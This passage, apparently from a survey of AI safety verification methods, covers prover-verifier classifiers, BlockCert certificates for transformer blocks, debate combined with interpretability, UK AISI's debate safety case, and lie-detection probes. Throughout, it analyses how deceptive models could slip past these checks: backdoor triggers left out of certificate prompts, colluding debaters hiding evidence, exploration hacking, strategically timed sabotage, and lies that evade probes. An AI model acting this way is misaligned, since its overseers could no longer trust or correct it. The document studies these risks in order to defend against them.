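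On ImageNet, the bound would be useless even with ideal values of κ and α. The theory covers two classes, so the researchers apply it to questions such as "candle or not?". If candles make up one image in 1,000, two random images have the same answer 99.8% of the time, and even meaningless concepts would have an average precision of 0.998. For a class that Arthur recognises 67% of the time, the bound can't exceed 0.67.

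The concepts Merlin selects usually make sense in the examples the researchers chose to show. For cowboy hats, its most frequent choices were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, they included "candle" and "advent" but also "yen", which has no obvious connection.

Morgana also can't expose a shortcut that works throughout the training data. On CLEVR-Hans3, certain colours or materials went with certain classes during training but not in the final test. When all the training images followed this pattern, Arthur's accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on images that broke it than on images that followed it, compared with 3.7 points for a similar classifier without provers. When 5% of the training images broke the pattern, the provers helped Arthur use these counterexamples, and the drop was 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the classifier without provers.

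Merlin's messages reveal parts or concepts of an input. Even with perfect precision, an auditor would learn only that these features are enough to determine the class, not how Arthur's weights turn them into an answer. The method also requires training a new classifier, so it cannot explain a language model that a company has already built.

### Certificates for transformer blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works directly with the weights. It takes one block of a transformer (a layer's attention and feed-forward steps), writes a replacement in a simple standard format, and attaches a certificate. The certificate records the prompts used, how closely the replacement matched the original on them, and a hash of each file. A small program can then check the files against their hashes, rerun the replacement, and confirm the reported figures.

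The error for each token is the length of the difference between the two residual stream vectors after the block. A block passes if at least 94% of tokens have an error below a small threshold, for which Andric gives 0.01 as an example. Tokens whose prediction loss barely changes must also account for at least 90% of the total loss.

Andric tested GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B. On two prompts, the average error for GPT-2's first block was about 2 × 10^−7. For each of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, an average of between 94.5% and 100% of tokens were within the threshold. For Llama, Andric certified three blocks, with errors of around 0.01. A TinyLlama made up entirely of replacement blocks had a perplexity within 0.00006 of the original's.

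Each replacement in these tests is a copy of the original block's weights, so the errors come only from numerical differences between the two programs that run the weights. The tests show that the format can reproduce a transformer block, but the replacements do not simplify or explain it. A circuit or a replacement network in the usual sense would be harder to certify.

To go from single blocks to a whole model, Andric proves a theorem about how errors accumulate. If block i has an error of at most ε_i on every possible input, and no block increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L_i, then the final outputs of the original model F and the rebuilt model F̂ satisfy

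‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σ_i ε_i × (the product of L_j over all later blocks j)

If each of three blocks has an error of 0.01 and a factor of 2, the limit is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. However, the estimated factors for five of TinyLlama's blocks were between 160,000 and 600,000. If all 22 blocks had a factor of 160,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone would give a limit above 10^106. The largest difference Andric measured in a partly rebuilt model was 2.13.

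Another experiment shows how pessimistic these factors are. Andric reduced the output of the feed-forward step in block 15 to about a third, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26. The change grew by a factor of about 10 over the six remaining blocks, to 42.23.

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Errors accumulate no faster than the formula allows | Proved in Lean for all inputs that meet the assumptions |
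| Limits on how much feed-forward steps amplify differences | Certified by a verification tool for five TinyLlama blocks, within a limited region |
| Each block's error | Measured on two to ten prompts |
| The rebuilt TinyLlama has the same perplexity | Measured on ten prompts |

The theorem requires a limit on each block's error for every input, which measurements on a few prompts can't provide. Andric's ten harder prompts contain 251 tokens. Even if these were independent random samples and none had failed, they would show only that fewer than about 1.2% of tokens fail.

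Some of the measured limits also look wrong. Andric lists 0.0066 as the largest error in TinyLlama's block 5, but that is also the average error reported for the block. If the threshold was 0.01, about 5% of the block's tokens exceeded it, so the largest error must have been above 0.01.

### What a dishonest author could still hide

Andric compares the method to proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety and the receiving computer checks the proof before running it. A compact proof is similar in that an untrusted author sends one message, which the checker can test without asking questions.

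A dishonest author can mislead more easily with a BlockCert certificate than with a compact proof. The checker would notice false figures, but the author chooses the prompts. If a block contained a backdoor and the author supplied a clean replacement, the certificate would pass as long as none of the prompts contained the trigger. The author of a compact proof can't choose the prompts, because the bound covers the whole input distribution.

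The checker could limit this freedom by choosing random prompts after the author has committed to the files, but those prompts could still miss a rare trigger.

The two methods also differ in how much work they save. BlockCert's checker repeats the original measurements, so checking the figures takes about as much work as producing them. A compact proof can take far less work than running every input, but so far only for single-layer models whose weights researchers understand. BlockCert works on a model with three billion parameters because it does not require anyone to understand the weights.

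A stronger certificate might pair a simplified block with an error bound that a verification tool has proved over a whole region of inputs, as researchers have done for circuits in small networks. Errors would still build up between blocks. If each block could amplify errors by a factor of 160,000, a block's error would have to be below 4 × 10^−11 to guarantee a difference of less than 1 after two more blocks.

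## Combining debate and questioning with evidence from inside the model

Debate and interactive proofs test a model's answers, while probes, features and circuits provide evidence about the computation behind them. Each could make up for a weakness of the other. A judge who can't follow an argument might still confirm that a certain feature was active, and a debater might explain what that feature means. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the two, most of them untested on large models.

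### Debaters who inspect each other

Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI includes debate with transparency tools (an older name for interpretability tools). A debater could use these tools to examine its opponent's activations and show the judge what it found. If one debater claimed that a software update was safe, the other might point to activations suggesting that the first represents the update as a security hole. Rewarding debaters for winning would also give them an incentive to build better interpretability tools than people have.

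No published experiment seems to have given language-model debaters or their judge access to activations, features or interpretability tools. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) comes closest, with two agents that argue about an image classifier's output, each in favour of a particular class. Their arguments are latent features, which the classifier extracts from an image before it picks a class. Each agent keeps its own record of which arguments support or attack a conclusion, so the two may interpret the same argument differently. In the paper's illustration, the agents discuss whether to eat at a pizzeria, and one treats pineapple on the pizza as a reason to go while the other treats it as a reason to stay away.

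In tests with two types of classifier on two datasets, these debates matched the classifiers' computations more faithfully than conventional explanation methods did. But the agents were explaining a prediction, with the help of a second model that stood in for the classifier. Neither agent was trying to convince a judge of a false claim, so the results don't show whether internal evidence makes it harder to cheat in a debate.

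Interpretability tools may also be of little use to a debater who can't interpret their output, a problem the AI agent in AuditBench often had.

### Ability without a motive

Critics object that access to a model's internals gives a debater the ability to expose deception but no incentive to do so. A deceptive model may cooperate with the debate only until it can pursue some other aim. If its opponent is a copy with the same aim, both may serve that aim better by concealing it, and the judge would see a lively debate in which neither side mentions the most important evidence.

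Supporters reply that developers could train a model specifically to expose deception in another model, using interpretability tools, and that this method only has to work until AI systems can help develop better ones. Critics answer that preventing the two models from cooperating is the whole problem, and that nobody knows at what level of ability the method would fail. A model trained on one definition of deception would also miss any deception that falls outside it.

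The objection is weaker when the judge can run the tools without a debater's help. Developers could also plant known faults in a model and measure how often the inspecting model reports them. However, an inspecting model that reports every planted fault might still hide a fault it shares with its opponent.

### Gaps in a safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours in place of one to two weeks of human work. It sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The argument rests on four claims:

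1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with another strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above ε.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

For the fourth claim, the developer must estimate how many bad actions serious harm would require. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes five bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and ε is 0.1%. If bad actions occur at random, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But a model that chose when to act badly could take five bad actions in 20% of runs and none in the rest, with the same average error rate. UK AISI identifies this as the worst case for guarantees based on learning theory, which usually treats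 failures as random.

In the sketch, the first claim has the most room for internal evidence. Training can appear to have finished because the debaters have found their best strategies, or because they are avoiding strategies that training would reward. UK AISI calls the second possibility exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so training never reinforces using it. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward.

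This also partly answers the objection about motive. A debater that hides evidence against its copy gives up a reward it could have won, so an exploration guarantee would cover that case without a definition of deception. But nobody knows how to get such a guarantee. UK AISI strongly expects that it will require new white-box techniques, such as a heuristic argument from the weights about why training stopped improving. Some of its other ideas need no interpretability. For instance, developers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that it wasn't holding back, although the opponent could itself hold back during the extra training.

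The sketch covers only low-stakes uses, in which a few mistakes do little damage. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, retraining the model afterwards would be too late, and developers would need evidence that the model won't behave differently once it is in use. UK AISI hopes that a method for eliciting bad contexts would help here too.

### The case for an internal component

A model may behave well on every test problem yet be able to identify a similar input on which it would behave badly. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI's alignment team said in an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), that finding such inputs efficiently "seems to require white-box search tools", which use access to the model's internals. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^18 ways to replace three tokens in a 50-token prompt. Random search would cover almost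 none of them, but gradients can show which replacements are likely to cause the bad behaviour.

Pfau's claim is about efficiency and is unproven. It is plausible for triggers that a gradient-based search can find, but wrong for those protected by cryptography, which no efficient search can find. Black-box methods can also do better than expected. In AuditBench, the best tool for finding hidden behaviours used only the model's output.

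Geoffrey Irving applies a similar argument to debate as a whole in *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the podcast's automatic transcript, he said that high confidence would probably require debate plus "some white box component". He mentioned several candidates, including mechanistic interpretability and methods inspired by physics, but said that none had fully succeeded and that researchers didn't quite know how they would interact with debate.

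Irving also said that a paper from the previous year on obfuscated arguments had a flaw and that a revision would be out soon. He didn't name the paper, but the description fits the work on prover-estimator debate, the protocol UK AISI had in mind for its safety case sketch. The simpler protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 might be able to replace prover-estimator debate for stable arguments.

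### Questioning a model while reading its activations

An auditor could also question a model directly and monitor its activations as it answers. When UK AISI proposed this, it knew of no earlier work on the idea.

Follow-up probes are a simple version of this. Cooney and colleagues trained one on conversations that include the question "did you lie?". They tested it and three other detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models. As with other probes, the follow-up probe's accuracy fell on lies that a model had learned in training.

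Their tests also included control questions. The models with a hidden belief about the user's gender answered 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions about other things, such as the user's age or hair colour. The models could honestly deny knowing the answers to the control questions, so the controls show how a probe responds to an honest denial from the same model. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would have to guess which questions are controls.

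Asking more questions helps only if the probe's mistakes are not too similar. Suppose a single answer gives an AUROC of 0.76, which corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation between the average scores for lies and honest answers. Averaging the scores of ten answers raises the AUROC to 0.99 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.83 if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, no number of questions would raise it above about 0.84.

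The tests by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues both used questions that followed a prepared form. An interrogator would instead choose each question based on earlier answers and probe scores, which could expose contradictions but also produce false alarms. If a probe flags 1% of honest answers and its errors are independent, an auditor who asks an honest model 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag. The auditor therefore has to account for all the questions asked, not just the one that raised suspicion.

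### Letting the judge recompute a tool's output

A protocol could use internal evidence as a citation, as an oracle's answer, or as something the prover has to explain. Nobody seems to have proved or tested the soundness of these designs for interpretability tools. The conditions below are inferences from existing results on debate and robust computations, and the numerical examples are illustrations.

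A debater would cite internal evidence by reporting a tool's output in a form the judge can recompute. Before the debate, the developer would commit to the weights and everyone would agree on the tool. If a debater said a feature had an activation of 7.3 at the word "No", the judge would run the model and the tool on the same prompt and compare the numbers, allowing for rounding. This would prevent factual errors like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where a judge dismissed a correct objection by citing code that didn't exist.

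The judge could check claims about more prompts than it can run. Suppose the proponent says a feature was active on 37 of 1,048,576 prompts, and the critic says the count is wrong. As in the debate about the contract, they can keep halving the disputed set. After 20 rounds one prompt is left, and the judge runs it.

Recomputing the numbers makes them reliable, but the conclusion is sound only if the feature also means what the debaters say it means and an honest critic can find and present any evidence that a misleading selection leaves out. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 1% of harmless responses. A debater who can choose from 500 harmless responses will find about five that seem to show deception, and the judge will confirm that the feature is active in each one. The critic can correct this impression only if it knows how often the feature is active in harmless responses.

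### Using a tool as an oracle

A lie detector could replace the person who serves as the oracle in protocols for tasks that rest on human judgement. A long computation would query the detector about thousands of responses, and the protocol would check the result by repeating only a few of those queries.

Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocol guarantees the right result if the computation can tolerate a certain share of wrong answers, where "wrong" means different from the oracle's answer. When the oracle is a tool, the protocol catches a prover that misreports the tool's output but not the tool's own mistakes.

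Suppose an auditor has 10,000 responses from a model, 620 of which are lies, and will reject the model if 500 or more are lies. Even if the tool misjudged any 100 responses, it would still flag at least 520, so the result is robust to errors on 1% of the responses. The table shows what happens if the tool never flags an honest response but misses some lies.

| | Tool misses 10% of lies | Tool misses 50% of lies |
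|---|---|---|
| Lies missed | 62 | 310 |
| Wrong answers among all 10,000 | 0.62% | 3.1% |
| Responses flagged | 558 | 310 |
| Verdict on the model | Rejected | Accepted |

A tool might miss 10% of lies in validation tests but 50% when the model has learned, deliberately or by accident, to lie in ways that the tool doesn't recognise. If the verifier repeats 300 of the questions, the tool returns the same results, so every check passes and the proof is valid even though its conclusion is false.

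Because robustness covers every pattern of up to 100 errors, it protects against a model that controls which answers are wrong, but not against one that can increase the number of errors. For soundness, the auditor therefore needs a limit on the tool's error rate for this model on the responses being checked. In principle, if the tool made no errors on 300 randomly chosen responses with known labels, that would show its error rate is below about 1%. But this test requires the auditor to label the model's lies reliably, and an auditor who could do that would hardly need the tool.

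A limit might instead come from knowledge of how models deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says the easiest case would be a feature that has to be active whenever a model lies. It cautions that lies may not share any such mechanism, and that simpler kinds of deception probably use separate ones. In that case, a low error rate on known lies would be little evidence of a low error rate on new ones.

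UK AISI has suggested a more cautious protocol for human judges that could also apply to tools. It would assume that a certain fraction of the answers is wrong, without knowing which ones, and test whether errors in some set of that size could reverse the result. If they could, it would report uncertainty. With 310 flags, another 190 missed lies would lead the auditor to reject the model. The auditor would still accept the model if the protocol allowed for 1% errors, but the result would be uncertain if it allowed for 2%. The auditor would still have to decide how many errors to allow for.

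### Making a prover explain a flag

A third possibility is to require an explanation whenever a probe flags an answer. Suppose a model reviews a company's accounts and reports no fraud, and the probe flags the word "no". A prover, perhaps a copy of the model, might explain that the probe is responding to the topic of fraud, not to a lie. The verifier can turn this explanation into predictions. If it is correct, an honest answer about fraud in a novel should also set off the probe, and a lie about the weather should not.

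The verifier would choose the tests at random after the prover had committed to its explanation. For soundness, each test must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false explanation. If that chance is 20% and the tests are independent, a false explanation survives 14 of them about 4% of the time. But nobody knows this chance for explanations of activations. A false explanation could also predict the probe's behaviour well. For example, the probe might respond both to the topic of fraud and to lies about it, and an explanation that correctly described its response to the topic would hide its response to the lies.

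An honest prover may also fail, because a model doesn't necessarily know why its activations took the values they did. If it couldn't explain a harmless flag, it would look dishonest. Cooney and colleagues found signs of unreliable introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the model most often used in earlier tests of this kind. A language model that describes another model's activations may also rely on its own knowledge and give a plausible description that has little to do with those activations.

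Developers would have to be careful about using the results in training, because penalising a model for flags it can't explain could teach it to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect. The procedure offers no protection against lies the probe misses, since only flagged answers require an explanation.

### Small circuits that call heuristic functions

Researchers might also understand only part of a model. AISI would represent such a model as a small Boolean circuit that calls heuristic functions nobody fully understands. Complexity theorists have used the same approach to study statistical fairness and differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing individuals' data.

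Suppose an AI agent decides whether to send a file using the rule

send = requested AND (public OR authorised)

Three heuristic functions determine whether someone requested the file, whether it is public, and whether its owner authorised sending it. The rule uses only these three yes-or-no answers, so a checker can go through all eight combinations and confirm that the agent never sends a private file without authorisation, provided the three functions are right. If each function is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the decision is wrong on at most 3%.

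These limits hold only for the distribution on which someone measured the errors. If the function for "authorised" contains a backdoor that returns "yes" whenever the request includes a secret signature, the agent sends the file even though the rule is correct. Understanding the circuit reduces a question about the whole model to questions about three functions, which someone still has to answer.

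This structure suits interactive proofs that relativise, because the circuit is fully written out and the heuristic functions can serve as oracles. Two debaters could agree on the circuit and narrow their dispute to one oracle call, such as whether the owner authorised sending a particular file, which a person could then settle. To use this on a real model, someone would first have to show that the circuit is faithful to the model. AISI also leaves open which safety tools fit this description.

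Small circuits might also help to define honesty. AISI's initial suggestion is roughly that a system is honest if no small circuit does much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. By analogy, if a simple probe could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, the model would seem to have information it wasn't using in its answers. This standard is weaker than correctness, since a model can honestly give its best guess and be wrong.

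### Verifying an answer without transparency

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc argued in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) that a person can verify some of a language model's claims without seeing the model's internals or knowing how it produced the answer. The person asks for details and checks them. If a check fails, they reject the claim. Each check that passes adds evidence, and they accept the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

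Unlike classical proofs, this protocol allows the person checking to make mistakes. It requires limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Given these limits, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses and no matter when the person stops. The questions can also depend on earlier answers, if each round includes a check, such as a random one with a fixed probability.

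In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts and checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If every conflicting schedule violates at least 10% of the requirements, such a schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks. If there are 200 requirements and a conflicting schedule may violate only one, the same assurance takes about 600 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check each requirement once.

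More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly 99% of the time in each round, a true claim passes 29 rounds only 75% of the time. Splitting a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if each becomes easy enough to carry out reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix multiplication example, which uses assumed values for the difficulty of each task, five small randomised checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while repeating the whole multiplication with the same effort does not.

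The theory has not yet been tested on people. In simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that a model had been instructed to defend, but these tests don't measure how reliably a person would check answers.

This work is consistent with Irving's view that high confidence needs an internal component, because the two concern different claims. If a schedule has a conflict, a random check has a known chance of finding it, but no known set of questions exposes a model's hidden aim at a guaranteed rate. Internal tools could provide suitable checks if researchers could guarantee how often those tools detect an aim that a model is trying to hide.
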